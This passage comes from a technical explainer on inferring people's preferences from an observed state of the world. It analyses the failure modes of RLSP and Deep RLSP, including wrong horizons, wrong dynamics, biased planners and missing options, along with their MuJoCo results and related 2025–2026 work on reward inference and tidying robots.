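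In the apple world, by contrast, the robot did worse. If Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have cared much about them, since she had time to collect many more. The three-step example shows how the estimate falls as the assumed horizon grows, even if the robot knows that the basket started empty:

| Assumed steps | Apples an indifferent Alice would add on average | Best $\theta$ after finding two |
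|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No upper limit |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.30 |

At $\theta=0$ the gradient of the log-likelihood is $(T+1)(4-T)/4$. It is positive for three steps, zero for four and negative for five or more. With four steps, an indifferent Alice would add two apples on average. With more steps, she would usually have added more than two, so the best explanation is that she was avoiding apples.

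The example exaggerates the danger because it makes collecting an apple as easy as resting. Suppose instead that collecting an apple takes four particular moves in a row, each chosen from five possible actions, and divide 100 steps into 25 rounds of four. An indifferent Alice succeeds in a round with probability 0.0016, so she ends up with exactly two apples about 0.07% of the time. If she likes apples just enough to succeed in 8% of rounds, she ends up with two about 28% of the time. Two apples are therefore about 380 times as likely if she mildly likes them as if she is indifferent. The estimated weight falls as the assumed horizon grows, but it can stay positive even for long horizons if the work is hard to do by accident.

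Inference did badly in the batteries world with a long horizon for another reason. If Alice had been acting for 100 steps, the observed state would mean that she waited until step 98 to put the battery in the train, and no reward function explains that well.

Shah and colleagues reply that a wrong horizon does no harm, because performance declines gradually to what the specified reward would achieve alone. That is reassuring if the specified reward is sensible, but in the apple world it is zero, so the robot would be left with no goal. A designer who mainly wants to prevent damage should prefer a horizon that is too long to one that is too short. If the robot has to find its task in the state, the designer needs a realistic horizon and should check whether the inferred task stays the same when the horizon changes.

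### How the world works

A robot that knows dust settles by itself learns little about Alice's preferences from a dusty vase. Suppose instead that the robot believes vases stay clean unless somebody makes them dirty. It might expect to find dust with probability 0.6 if Alice likes dust, 0.02 if she doesn't care and 0.001 if she wants the vase clean. If it starts from equal priors and sees a dusty vase, it becomes about 97% sure that she likes dust, and it may then spread dust itself.

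*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that nearly all models of how people turn rewards into behaviour are sensitive to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor. An observer who assumes either can infer a reward whose best policies differ from those of the true reward. Skalse shows that this applies to all three standard models of behaviour, including the maximum causal entropy model that RLSP uses. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics or the discount factor is enough to remove the guarantee of an accurate inference.

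Suppose a tree drops apples at random when shaken, and Alice doesn't care whether she shakes it. An observer believes that shaking brings down an apple half the time. Under that belief, a reward of +1 when an apple falls and −1 when none does averages zero, so it explains her indifference as well as zero reward does. If apples in fact fall 80% of the time, the same reward averages +0.6 per shake, and a robot that maximises it will keep shaking trees.

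The proofs allow rewards that depend on how each step turns out, as this one does. RLSP's rewards depend only on a state's features, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. The theorems also concern what an observer can guarantee, and an observer without a guarantee may still often be right. But the inference also fails with the reward for dust, which depends only on a feature of the state.

A missing feature can cause a similar mistake. If no feature in the batteries world had recorded whether the train was running, RLSP would have had to explain the missing battery entirely by a dislike of batteries.

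Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn dynamics from a single observed state. They suggest the robot could learn how the world works while acting in it and update the inferred preferences as its model improves. Until the model is good, though, the robot would act on inferences like the one about dust.

### Whether she had finished

RLSP assumes that Alice's episode ends when the robot arrives, although she will usually go on acting afterwards. Rohin Shah, the 2019 paper's first author, has criticised this assumption with the example of a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of packed boxes. In the model, Alice gets no value from anything that happens after the robot arrives, so her wish to live somewhere else can't explain the boxes. The robot wrongly infers that she likes having boxes in her living room for its own sake.

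Shah says the team carried the fixed ending over from IRL, where it is more reasonable because the observer sees a whole demonstration. They noticed the problem only when they were nearly done, and the results were good enough that they didn't redo the work with an infinite horizon.

The fixed ending also distorts the robot's estimate of how strong a goal is, even when the robot has identified the goal correctly. In the three-step example, an apple added at the last step counts once, because the episode then ends. If Alice expects to benefit from the basket for ten more steps, the apples she adds at the three steps are worth $13\theta$, $12\theta$ and $11\theta$ to her. The best estimate of $\theta$ after finding two apples is then about 0.06 instead of 0.39. RLSP would overstate her interest in apples by a factor of nearly seven, which matters when the robot must weigh apples against something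 else.

Shah and colleagues raise a related worry about long plans made up of smaller ones. If the assumed horizon covers only part of such a plan, the robot may infer a bad reward, especially if it has little idea where Alice started. They say they don't know whether this will be a problem in practice. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans raise the more general concern that machine learning is good at predicting the signals it observes but less useful for determining whether a model's unobserved variables have the right values. A liking for boxes predicts a room full of boxes very well, so the robot can fit the observed state without having found Alice's real goal.

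### One person with fixed preferences

RLSP attributes the whole observed state to one person. Suppose two people who put the same weight on apples each had three steps to add apples to the same basket. If they didn't care about apples, they would add three on average, so finding only two is evidence of a mild dislike. The gradient at $\theta=0$ is −2, compared with +1 for Alice alone. A robot that doesn't know about the second person would get the sign of the preference wrong.

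The inference can also go wrong when people who want different things have acted on the same state. If Alice keeps turning the heating up to 24 degrees and Bob keeps turning it down to 18, a robot that knows only about Alice and finds the heating at 18 will attribute Bob's preference to her.

Shah and colleagues suggest that modeling several people could help. Each person would have their own task, such as going to the black door, but all would share background preferences, such as not breaking vases. A robot could then infer the tasks from what differs between people and the prohibitions from what they have in common. Shah and colleagues propose this as future work and have not tested it. The robot would also need some evidence of who did what, which a single basket doesn't provide.

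One person can also want different things at different times. According to a later summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, IRL usually assumes a policy that stays the same over time and a single reward function behind it. RLSP lets Alice's policy change as the end of the episode approaches, but it keeps her reward weights fixed. Suppose she wanted apples in the morning and lost interest at noon. A recording would show that she had stopped collecting them, but the robot sees only how many are in the basket, not when she put them there.

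### How well she plans

The Boltzmann rule treats Alice's mistakes as random, but real people also make systematic ones. Suppose she thinks only about the next state. She then adds an apple with the same probability, $\sigma(\theta)$, at each of the three steps. Two apples are most probable when that probability is 2/3, which gives a $\theta$ of about 0.69. RLSP assumes that she looks ahead to the end, so it would estimate $\theta$ at 0.39 and underestimate how much she values apples.

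Behaviour alone can't separate Alice's goal from her way of planning, which limits the obvious remedy of inferring both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. It defines a *planner* as anything that turns a reward into a policy, and shows that for any reward and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. If Alice fills baskets with apples, she may like apples and plan well, hate apples and always choose what she likes least, or have zero reward and a planner that picks apples regardless.

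Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the explanation in which Alice hates apples is about as simple as the one in which she likes them. The explanation with zero reward is among the simplest. Watching Alice in more situations doesn't help either, because their argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every state.

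They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the person's reward or planner that can't be learned from observation. RLSP builds one in by setting Alice's reliability $\beta$ to 1. With $\beta=-1$ she would usually choose the worse option, and the best estimate from two apples would change from 0.39 to −0.39 but fit equally well.

The theorem rules out learning a person's goals from behaviour without any assumptions about that person, but RLSP does make such assumptions. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. A designer could try to write some of these down. The practical question is whether a simple assumption, such as that Alice usually picks what is better for her, is close enough to the truth.

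Shah and three colleagues tested this in simulated gridworlds, as he described in an interview with Filan. They simulated people who were overconfident, underconfident or short-sighted, or who overvalued immediate rewards in one of two ways. A neural network then learned the planner and the reward together. Without further assumptions, a robot that optimised the learned rewards earned about zero true reward on average, as the impossibility result would suggest. The researchers then assumed either that the person was close to optimal or that the true rewards for half the tasks were known. Each assumption gave slightly better results than a standard model of the person.

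The comparison favoured learning the biases, because the standard models also had to use an imprecise neural planner that they don't normally need. Shah said in the interview that he now mostly agrees with the case for the Boltzmann rule, which gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. But an observer using it will take a mistake that someone makes every time for something she wants. All these experiments gave the observer whole records of behaviour, so separating biases from goals should be harder still with one observed state.

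### What else she could have done

If the robot treats the observed state as Alice's implicit choice, it has to know what else she could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the robot is wrong about those options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

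In the basket example, this kind of mistake can reverse the inferred goal. Suppose Alice wanted to leave as many apples in the basket as possible, but only two were ripe, so she could leave zero, one or two. She left two. The robot wrongly believes that the basket started with two apples and that she could have left anywhere from two to five. Since it thinks she left the smallest number possible, it concludes that she dislikes apples.

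Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated them in four gridworlds containing lava, using demonstrations rather than observed states. They measured how much true reward the robot lost by having the wrong list of options. The median loss was zero in every class. The average loss was about 2.06 in the class that matches the basket example, where the best option is only on the robot's list and that list omits some of the person's real options. It was 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's options plus a better one she didn't have. It was close to zero when the best option was on both lists.

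Freedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to give the robot a generous list of options. If the list at the basket includes every count from zero to five, and each apple is worth $\theta$ in the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$, the robot's best estimate of $\theta$ is about −0.17. The sign is still wrong, but the estimate is close to zero, which would mean indifference, whereas with the shorter list it has no lower limit. The advice is based mostly on tests in which the researchers drew the options at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and this fairly natural restriction also led the robot to a very inaccurate belief.

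### Preferences nobody had to act on

Shah and colleagues point out that the world can suit people without their having made it so. People want to breathe, for example, but nobody put the oxygen in the atmosphere for that purpose. The air remains breathable in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that they care about it. It could even infer the reverse of what they want. People add carbon dioxide to the air when they burn fuel to keep warm, and a robot might conclude that they like carbon dioxide, just as it concluded from the used battery that they dislike batteries.

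Shah and colleagues think this has limited relevance to household robots but may become important for more capable systems. A household has smaller examples, such as a load-bearing wall that Alice has never thought of removing. As with the far-away vase, the robot gives the wall a near-zero weight because it lacks evidence, and it may do serious damage if it takes that weight to mean that Alice doesn't care about the wall.

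The table lists signs that one of these assumptions has failed, along with a way to check each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of a weight depends on the assumed starting state | The robot can't tell what Alice did from what was already there | Find out how such places usually start, and look for traces of recent work, such as bare trees |
| All weights stay close to the prior | The assumed horizon is too short | Run the inference again with a longer horizon |
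| The robot infers prohibitions but no task | The assumed horizon is too long | Shorten the horizon and see whether a task appears |
| The robot infers a wish for something like dust | The world model lacks a natural process | Simulate the world without Alice and see whether the same thing appears |
| The robot values a by-product or a tool, such as moving boxes | Alice's plan continues after the robot arrives, or a feature is missing | Extend the simulation beyond the robot's arrival, and ask Alice what the object is for |
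| The inferred preferences conflict with what Alice says she wants | Somebody else changed the state, or her preferences changed | Find out who made each change and when |
| The robot rewards what looks like a repeated mistake | Alice has a systematic bias | Watch her do a task whose goal she has stated |
| The observed state is the worst of those the robot thinks Alice could have left, by what she says she wants | The robot has the wrong list of options | Add options to the list, and ask Alice which of them she had |
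| Something vital has a weight near zero | Nobody ever had to act to obtain or protect it | Ask whether Alice's actions could have changed it, and if not, treat her preference as unknown |

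## Scaling up with learned models

RLSP can't run at all in most worlds, because it keeps a running total for every state at every time step. This is feasible in the small apple world, but not for the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The half-cheetah's state is a list of 17 numbers for the positions and speeds of its body and joints. If a program divided the range of each number into only ten parts, it would have $10^{17}$ states to update at every step.

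Deep RLSP, which Lindner and Shah introduced in 2021, avoids the full sum by sampling likely pasts.

### Running the simulation in reverse

An ordinary simulation alternates between choosing an action and working out the next state. Deep RLSP starts at the observed state $s_0$ and alternates in the other direction. It guesses which action produced the current state, then guesses the state in which the person took that action, and repeats this for $T$ steps. The probability of a past is the product of these guesses:

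$$p(\text{past}\mid s_0,\theta)=\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi^{-1}(a_t\mid s_{t+1},\theta)\;\mathcal T^{-1}(s_t\mid a_t,s_{t+1},\theta)$$

Here $\pi^{-1}$ is the *inverse policy*, which gives the probability of each action given the state that followed it. $\mathcal T^{-1}$ is the *inverse environment dynamics*, which gives the state before the action. Each guess needs only the state one step later, because a state contains everything that affects what happens next.

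The three-step apple example shows that this gives the right pasts. The basket started empty and now holds two apples, with $\theta=0$. Alice's last action was adding an apple in two of the three equally likely pasts, so the inverse policy picks "add" with probability 2/3. If it picks "add", the basket held one apple before that, and the previous action was "add" with probability 1/2. Continuing back to the start produces each of the three pasts a third of the time. No sample is wasted on a past that ends with zero, one or three apples.

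### What the algorithm has to learn

In MuJoCo, Deep RLSP learns its features from recordings of the simulated robot instead of being given a list of features such as apples in the basket. In most of the experiments, the recorded robot moved at random. A *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to encode its input so that the input can be reconstructed, turns each state into 30 numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers.

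Lindner and Shah reject using a neural network to learn the whole reward, including its features. This is possible in principle, but one state contains too little information to determine which features matter. The network might learn a reward of 1 in the observed state $s_0$ and 0 everywhere else, and the robot would then treat $s_0$ as a target.

The forward policy, which predicts what Alice would do under the current weights, comes from *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This matches the assumption that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. The inverse policy learns from the forward policy's behaviour to predict each action from the state that followed it. Because quite different actions can lead to similar states, it outputs a blend of five bell curves instead of a single best guess. The inverse dynamics model learns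 from 1,000 runs of random movement. The forward dynamics don't need to be learned, because MuJoCo provides them.

### One round of the loop

Each round of Deep RLSP has four steps:

1. SAC trains the forward policy on the current reward for a limited time, 10,000 simulator steps for the cheetah, and the inverse policy learns from the result.
2. The algorithm simulates backwards from $s_0$ for $T$ steps and averages the feature totals of the pasts it gets.
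3. From the states where those pasts begin, it simulates forwards for $T$ steps with the current policy and averages the feature totals again.
4. It subtracts the forward average from the backward average and moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the difference.

The difference estimates the gradient that RLSP computes exactly:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)\approx\mathbb E_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}f(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}f(s'_t)\Big]$$

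The two averages don't cancel, even though the backward models are meant to be inverses of the forward ones, because only the backward runs have to pass through $s_0$. In Lindner and Shah's example, the vase is unbroken in $s_0$, but the current guess is that Alice wants it broken. The vase is intact in the backward runs, while the policy smashes it in the forward runs, so the update raises the weight on intact vases.

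The horizon $T$ starts at 1 and grows by one step when the difference becomes small, or after ten updates, up to a maximum of 10. Lindner and Shah found this gradual lengthening crucial, because short backward and forward runs are much easier to reconcile than long ones.

The estimate leaves out RLSP's correction for luck. Lindner and Shah justify this by saying that the correction averages zero and takes a lot of computation. It averages zero over all the states Alice might have left, but not over the pasts that lead to one particular state. In the earlier tree-shaking example, leaving it out makes the gradient three times too large when an apple falls, so the robot would give Alice credit for her luck. The omission hardly matters in MuJoCo, where the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result, but it would matter in tasks like tree shaking, where the result depends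 on chance.

Deep RLSP also discards most of the available information about the earlier state. An observer who sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if she started in Tokyo than if she started in New York. The inverse models could learn this difference only from runs that begin where she did, but Lindner and Shah train them on more varied data. This also means the algorithm works without a known starting point, and $T$ no longer has to match the time Alice actually spent.

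The drawback is a possible false solution in which the earlier state equals the observed state and Alice did nothing. The backward and forward runs then agree perfectly, and the weights stop changing. Lindner and Shah didn't run into this problem. The speeds included in each state may have prevented it in their MuJoCo tests, since a cheetah in mid-stride can't have been standing there all along. A basket could have held two apples from the start, but Deep RLSP still harvested in the apple gridworld, so the false solution isn't inevitable there either.

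### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

To test Deep RLSP on tasks with a known reward, Lindner and Shah trained a policy with SAC on each task's true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. Deep RLSP received only those states and averaged the gradients when there were several. Lindner and Shah then used SAC to train a new policy from scratch on the inferred reward, for two million steps in the cheetah and hopper tasks, and scored it with the true reward.

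The comparison includes AverageFeatures, which rewards similarity to the average observed state, and Waypoints, which rewards similarity to the best-matching observed state. The last method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. GAIL had more information because it also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed.

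The table shows average returns over three random seeds, given 10 observed states, with standard errors in brackets. The second column is the score of the policy that produced the states.

| Task | Source policy | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1000 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) | 1000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forward | 13236 | 6917 (421) | 6245 (2352) | −10 (23) | −296 (172) |
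| Cheetah, backward | 13361 | 7917 (249) | 12829 (651) | −80 (388) | −283 (45) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3274 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) | 813 (200) |
| Hopper, a fall costs a penalty | 3363 | 2998 (62) | 3103 (64) | 709 (133) | 784 (229) |

Deep RLSP got the cheetah to run in the right direction, with a little over half the source policy's score. With a single state, it scored 4591 forward and 5730 backward, though the scores varied much more between seeds. Scores were slightly lower with fifty states than with ten in both directions.

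The pendulum average of 335 doesn't describe a typical run. One perfect run of 1000 and two runs close to zero would give this average and a standard error of about 333. Lindner and Shah also tried giving more weight to simulated pasts that began in a plausible starting state. With 10 states the pendulum average rose to 667, which fits two successes and one failure, but with 1 or 50 states it fell to about 5. Three seeds are too few to tell whether the change helped.

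The source policy also makes the test easier than the real problem. Lindner and Shah point out that a MuJoCo state includes velocities, so even one snapshot carries some information about movement. The simulated person was a policy trained with SAC and behaved almost exactly as Deep RLSP assumes people do, so the experiments don't test how the method handles the biases and planning mistakes of a real Alice. The simulated person and the robot also shared a body, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour, whereas a robot that finds a basket somebody else filled has to work out its own way of continuing.

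### How much the simulated past contributes

The AverageFeatures result is the most troubling in the table. The method uses no inverse models and no reasoning about past behaviour, yet it makes the cheetah run backwards at 96% of the source policy's score, against 59% for Deep RLSP. It still scores 12443 with only one observed state. For running forwards, the difference between the two methods is too small relative to the variation between seeds to favour either.

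Lindner and Shah conclude that a single state specifies running very well. The linear reward probably explains why, as it did with the apples. Suppose one learned feature roughly tracks forward speed. A snapshot of a sprinting cheetah already captures its speed, so this feature has a large value and AverageFeatures gives it a large weight. More speed then earns more reward, and a robot that maximises the reward runs as fast as it can.

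Balancing a pendulum is different because the pole has to stay near the middle of its range, and increasing any simple quantity is likely to tip it over. That may be why AverageFeatures scored only between 3 and 6 on this task. But Deep RLSP's pendulum scores are too erratic to support a strong conclusion.

A better test used behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. Lindner and Shah ran an algorithm that discovers distinct skills without a reward and kept the two cheetah skills that weren't some form of running. In one, the cheetah makes big leaps, and in the other it balances on its front leg while moving slowly forward. From one state of the balancing skill, Deep RLSP learned to make the cheetah balance on that leg and hop slowly forward. The movement was more erratic than the original, and the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. AverageFeatures and Waypoints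 produced nothing like either skill.

The argument from effort applies to a cheetah balanced on one leg, because random flailing will almost never end in that pose, so few pasts lead to it. The low joint speeds also show that the cheetah isn't halfway through a flip. A cheetah in mid-leap is less informative, since many kinds of jump pass through a similar position. Given one state from the leaping skill, Deep RLSP learned a policy that hopped erratically. With ten states the policy made slightly bigger jumps, and with fifty it matched the original skill fairly well.

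The balancing result is the best evidence that simulating the past helps in a continuous world, but the researchers judged it by watching the videos themselves. They had trained a classifier to tell the learned behaviour from the original, but discarded this measure because the obviously bad AverageFeatures policies were about as hard to distinguish as the good ones. The comparison would have been more convincing if the viewers hadn't known which method produced each video. GAIL also did reasonably well. From a single transition it balanced the cheetah on its front leg and head, though it barely moved forward, and it lost the skill when given 10 or 50 transitions.

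### Two scores for the same hopper

The hopper is a one-legged robot that should travel forward by jumping. The same Deep RLSP policies, learned from 10 observed states, scored either 47 or 2998 depending on how the experimenters treated a fall.

In the standard version, a fall ends the episode. The usual hopper reward gives 1 point for every step the robot stays up, plus points for forward speed, so standing still scored higher than jumping and falling. The Deep RLSP hoppers jumped but often fell forward, and they collected only a few dozen points before the episode ended. GAIL's hoppers stood still or toppled slowly. Standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns close to 1,000 points, and GAIL scored 991 with one transition.

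Lindner and Shah noticed the problem because the policies looked better in the videos than in their scores. They scored the same policies again in a version of the environment where a fall lowers the score but doesn't end the episode. Deep RLSP's score rose to 2998, close to the source policy's 3363, while GAIL's stayed about the same.

The score of 2998 shows that Deep RLSP inferred the direction and manner of travel, and the score of 47 shows that it did not learn to stay upright. The lower score would matter to someone who wanted a robot to carry fragile objects. The 2998 is also the best of three results. Deep RLSP scored 1850 with one state and 1667 with fifty, and AverageFeatures scored higher in all three cases.

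### Where the method breaks down

The simulated past can't reach back very far. Each backward guess builds on the previous one, so small errors grow. If an error grew by 20% per step, it would be about 6 times as large after 10 steps and 237 times as large after 30. Lindner and Shah tried horizons of up to 30 steps and got worse results than with 10, because the trajectories looked reasonable for the first 10 steps and then deteriorated. Ten steps of the simulated cheetah last half a second. Lindner and Shah suspect that this short horizon is also why the balancing cheetah tends to fall over eventually. To reconstruct how Alice filled a basket over a morning, a robot would need either far better models or much longer time steps.

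The inferred rewards can also fail when a robot optimises them too thoroughly. The good balancing behaviour came from policies that SAC had trained only briefly in each round. When Lindner and Shah optimised the final reward thoroughly, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips, and the leaping cheetah jumped very erratically. The reward therefore led to balancing only when the optimiser was weak. In early experiments, training the policy for longer in each round reduced the problem, but testing this fully required too much computation.

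Deep RLSP also depends on a simulator, and no exact simulator exists for a robot in a kitchen. When a learned forward model replaced MuJoCo, the algorithm found rewards and policies that worked in the model but not in the actual environment.

For the pendulum, the algorithm also needed expert data. A pole under random control falls almost at once, so the inverse model had no examples of a balanced one to train on, and Lindner and Shah added recordings of an expert policy that balances it. These recordings supplied much of the answer, because the features and the backward model were trained on the behaviour that the algorithm was supposed to infer. The same difficulty would arise wherever random behaviour rarely reaches the interesting states, and those are the cases where effort is most informative about the goal.

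### Better backward models since 2021

Lindner and Shah hoped that progress in learned world models would improve their method, Deep RLSP. Some recent models can run backwards, though they were built for other purposes. *LeHami* (2026) learns the motion of a pendulum from video frames and can reconstruct earlier moments from a later one. It estimates the angle equally well in both directions. Its speed estimates beat both baselines for up to 20 steps when the pendulum swings freely, and up to 10 when a motor drives it. In the motor-driven case, the researchers supplied the actual past forces, which Deep RLSP would have to guess.

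*Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a backward model alongside a forward one to improve the forward model's description of the world, then plans without the backward model. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reversed movements as extra training data for robot arms. It feeds each reversed step to a learned forward model and discards the step if the predicted result is too far from the state it should lead to. Deep RLSP could filter its simulated pasts in the same way, although an inaccurate forward model would make the filter unreliable.

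A related kind of model infers the action from the states before and after it. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that the errors of such models accumulate at the edges of their training data, where a world model most needs reliable examples. The balanced pendulum was a problem of this kind. The survey adds that these models assume nearly every change can be explained by only one action, which is wrong when several actions have the same outcome. Deep RLSP's blend of bell curves partly addresses this second problem.

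### Learning rewards without recorded actions

Robots can now learn rewards by watching a task without a record of the actions, but they see more than one state. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, taught a real robot to pick up and place objects this way. After under 40 minutes of training, it succeeded 82% of the time. On the same budget, standard reinforcement learning with a reward reached 0%, and copying the demonstrator's recorded actions reached 12%. This is much closer to practical use than results in the MuJoCo simulator, but somebody still has to demonstrate the task.

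*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers tasks that have stages, such as collecting an item and then delivering it. A weighted sum of the current features can't express such a task unless one feature records the stage. The method looks for pairs of histories after which the expert behaves differently on the same square. If the expert heads for the drop-off point after one history and the pickup point after the other, the two histories must have led to different stages. In a 4-by-4 grid, the method recovered the stages and the meaning of each square exactly, apart from their names. A patrol task with histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million such pairs, and choosing informative pairs cut this to about 292,000.

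Despite the title, the method needs more than states, because it assumes the observer knows how likely the expert is to take each action after each history. An observer who sees only a basket has no second history to compare.

Language models can supply background knowledge that a cheetah simulator lacks, such as what people usually do with apples. But the recent tests give the models some clue to the goal besides the state itself. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the model sees one or more actions and chooses from a list of possible goals. In *TaskGround* (2026), an agent works out a household task from a complete scene and a user request whose meaning depends on that scene. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores how close a state is to a goal already stated in words.

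### Finishing a half-arranged room

Research on tidying comes closest to the half-filled basket. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023), in *ConSOR*, gave a program a single scene in which some household objects were already in containers and others were still on a table. The program had to put the rest away following an unstated scheme, such as grouping objects by type or putting one of everything in each container. It learned from pairs of unfinished and finished scenes, without labels for the schemes. On new arrangements of familiar objects, it got the whole scene right 98% to 100% of the time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did so 36% to 41% of the time on three of the schemes and 4% of the time on the scheme with one of everything.

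Those scenes followed four fixed rules. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tested the same program on arrangements by 72 real people. The program put only 37% of the objects where the person had put them, and only 31% when the furniture was of a kind it had not been trained on. A method that used GPT-4 and also had the person's earlier arrangements reached 59%. Some of the apparent errors may be harmless, because people often accept several places for the same object. Both language models are years out of date, so the results don't show how well a current one would do.

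The tidying program infers an unstated goal from one observed state and, unlike Deep RLSP, has been tested on real people's choices. But it doesn't simulate the past, and none of the other methods from 2025 and 2026 described here does so when inferring a goal. The program has instead learned what finished scenes tend to look like. Because its input records only where things are, it would treat two apples in a basket the same way whether Alice had picked them or a chute had dropped them there.

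The robot also has help with the question of whether Alice had finished, because Ramachandruni and colleagues assume it knows which objects are already in place and which still need putting away. They note that this is easy with a bag of new groceries and harder with things lying around a living room. In the orchard, nothing indicates whether the apples still on the trees are meant to go in the basket.

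## Acting on the inferred goal

Once RLSP has inferred a reward, the robot can plan with it as it would with any other. However, the inferred reward tends to be so high in the observed state that the best plan is to stay there. This status quo bias also made RLSP hard to test.

The bias is useful when the robot's job is to avoid damage. In the vase room, no vases are broken, so the robot can only make things worse. The apple basket still has room. Alice only had time to put in two apples, but the robot has more time, and a positive reward of $\theta$ per apple makes three apples better than two, so it continues. If the basket could hold only two apples, the same $\theta$ would give the robot no reason to add another.

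### What two apples could mean

Harvesting therefore depends on a reward that extends beyond anything Alice did. At least two other rewards explain the scene without extending that way. Alice may have wanted exactly two apples in the basket, so that the reward is $w$ whenever it holds two. Or she may have wanted the exact current state, including the position of every apple and the robot, so that the reward is $w$ in $s_0$ and zero everywhere else.

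In the three-step example, where Alice adds an apple or rests at each step, the count is the whole state, so these two rewards are the same. The probability of a past is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If Alice adds two apples and then rests, she spends two steps with exactly two apples in the basket and earns $2w$. The other two pasts that end with two apples earn $w$ each. Dividing by the sum over all eight possible pasts gives

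$$p(2\mid w)=\frac{e^{2w}+2e^{w}}{e^{2w}+3e^{w}+4}$$

At $w=1$ this probability is about 0.66, and it approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The reward for more apples never gives two apples a probability above about 0.45, so the data fit "exactly two" better. RLSP infers "more apples" because its features can't express "exactly two".

The restriction comes from the features, not the weighted sum. If the designer added the square of the apple count $n$ as a feature, weights of 4 on the count and −1 on its square would give a reward of $4n-n^2$, which is highest at two. A robot with that feature could conclude that Alice had finished. But every added feature makes it easier to fit the observed state too closely, and a reward that could depend on the state in any way could single out $s_0$, so the designer has to decide which goals are plausible before the robot looks at the basket.

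### Finished or unfinished

Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that Alice puts a weight of 0.5 on every apple or gets a reward of 1 for exactly two. After seeing two apples, it should be about 60% sure that she wanted exactly two. The two apples are only weak evidence for that goal, and the 60% figure assumes that she had three steps.

Alice might have stopped at two apples because two were enough, or because somebody called her away. If both explanations make the scene equally likely, the state gives the robot no evidence for one over the other, however long it looks at the basket. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when two possible worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on those observations is wrong at least half the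 time in at least one of the worlds. If the robot harvests with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ in one world and at most $1-q$ in the other, and these can't both exceed one half.

The robot needs evidence that is more probable under one explanation than the other, and an unfinished pattern can provide it. Suppose the apples are in a tray with six hollows, four of them empty. If someone who wanted only two apples would choose such a tray 10% of the time, and someone who wanted more would choose it 90% of the time, the probability that Alice had finished drops from 60% to about 14%.

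Tools left out can also indicate whether someone had finished. If Alice leaves her ladder against the tree 20% of the time when she has finished and 90% of the time when she hasn't, finding it there lowers the chance that she had finished from 60% to 25%. If she never puts her ladder away, finding it there doesn't change that chance. RLSP in the apple world could not use either clue, because it has no features for hollows or ladders, and its model of Alice doesn't distinguish stopping from being interrupted.

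A second observation is often more informative if Alice has had a chance to act in between. Suppose she spends three more steps beside the basket, planning as before, and it still holds two apples. The probability of this is about 2% if she wants more apples and 54% if she wants exactly two. The robot's confidence that she had finished therefore rises from 60% to about 98%.

For a similar reason, *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives a household robot several demonstrations along with a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple". A single demonstration may show several regularities at once, so it doesn't determine which preference matters. A basket is even more ambiguous because it doesn't show the behaviour itself.

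The robot can also ask Alice, or put in a third apple and see whether she takes it out. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists interventions and reliable statements of preference among the things that can separate two otherwise indistinguishable worlds.

### Adding an instruction

A robot usually has an instruction as well as the observed state. The instruction tends to conflict with the status quo because, as Shah and Krasheninnikov put it, chores are a way in which people want their house to be different from how it is now.

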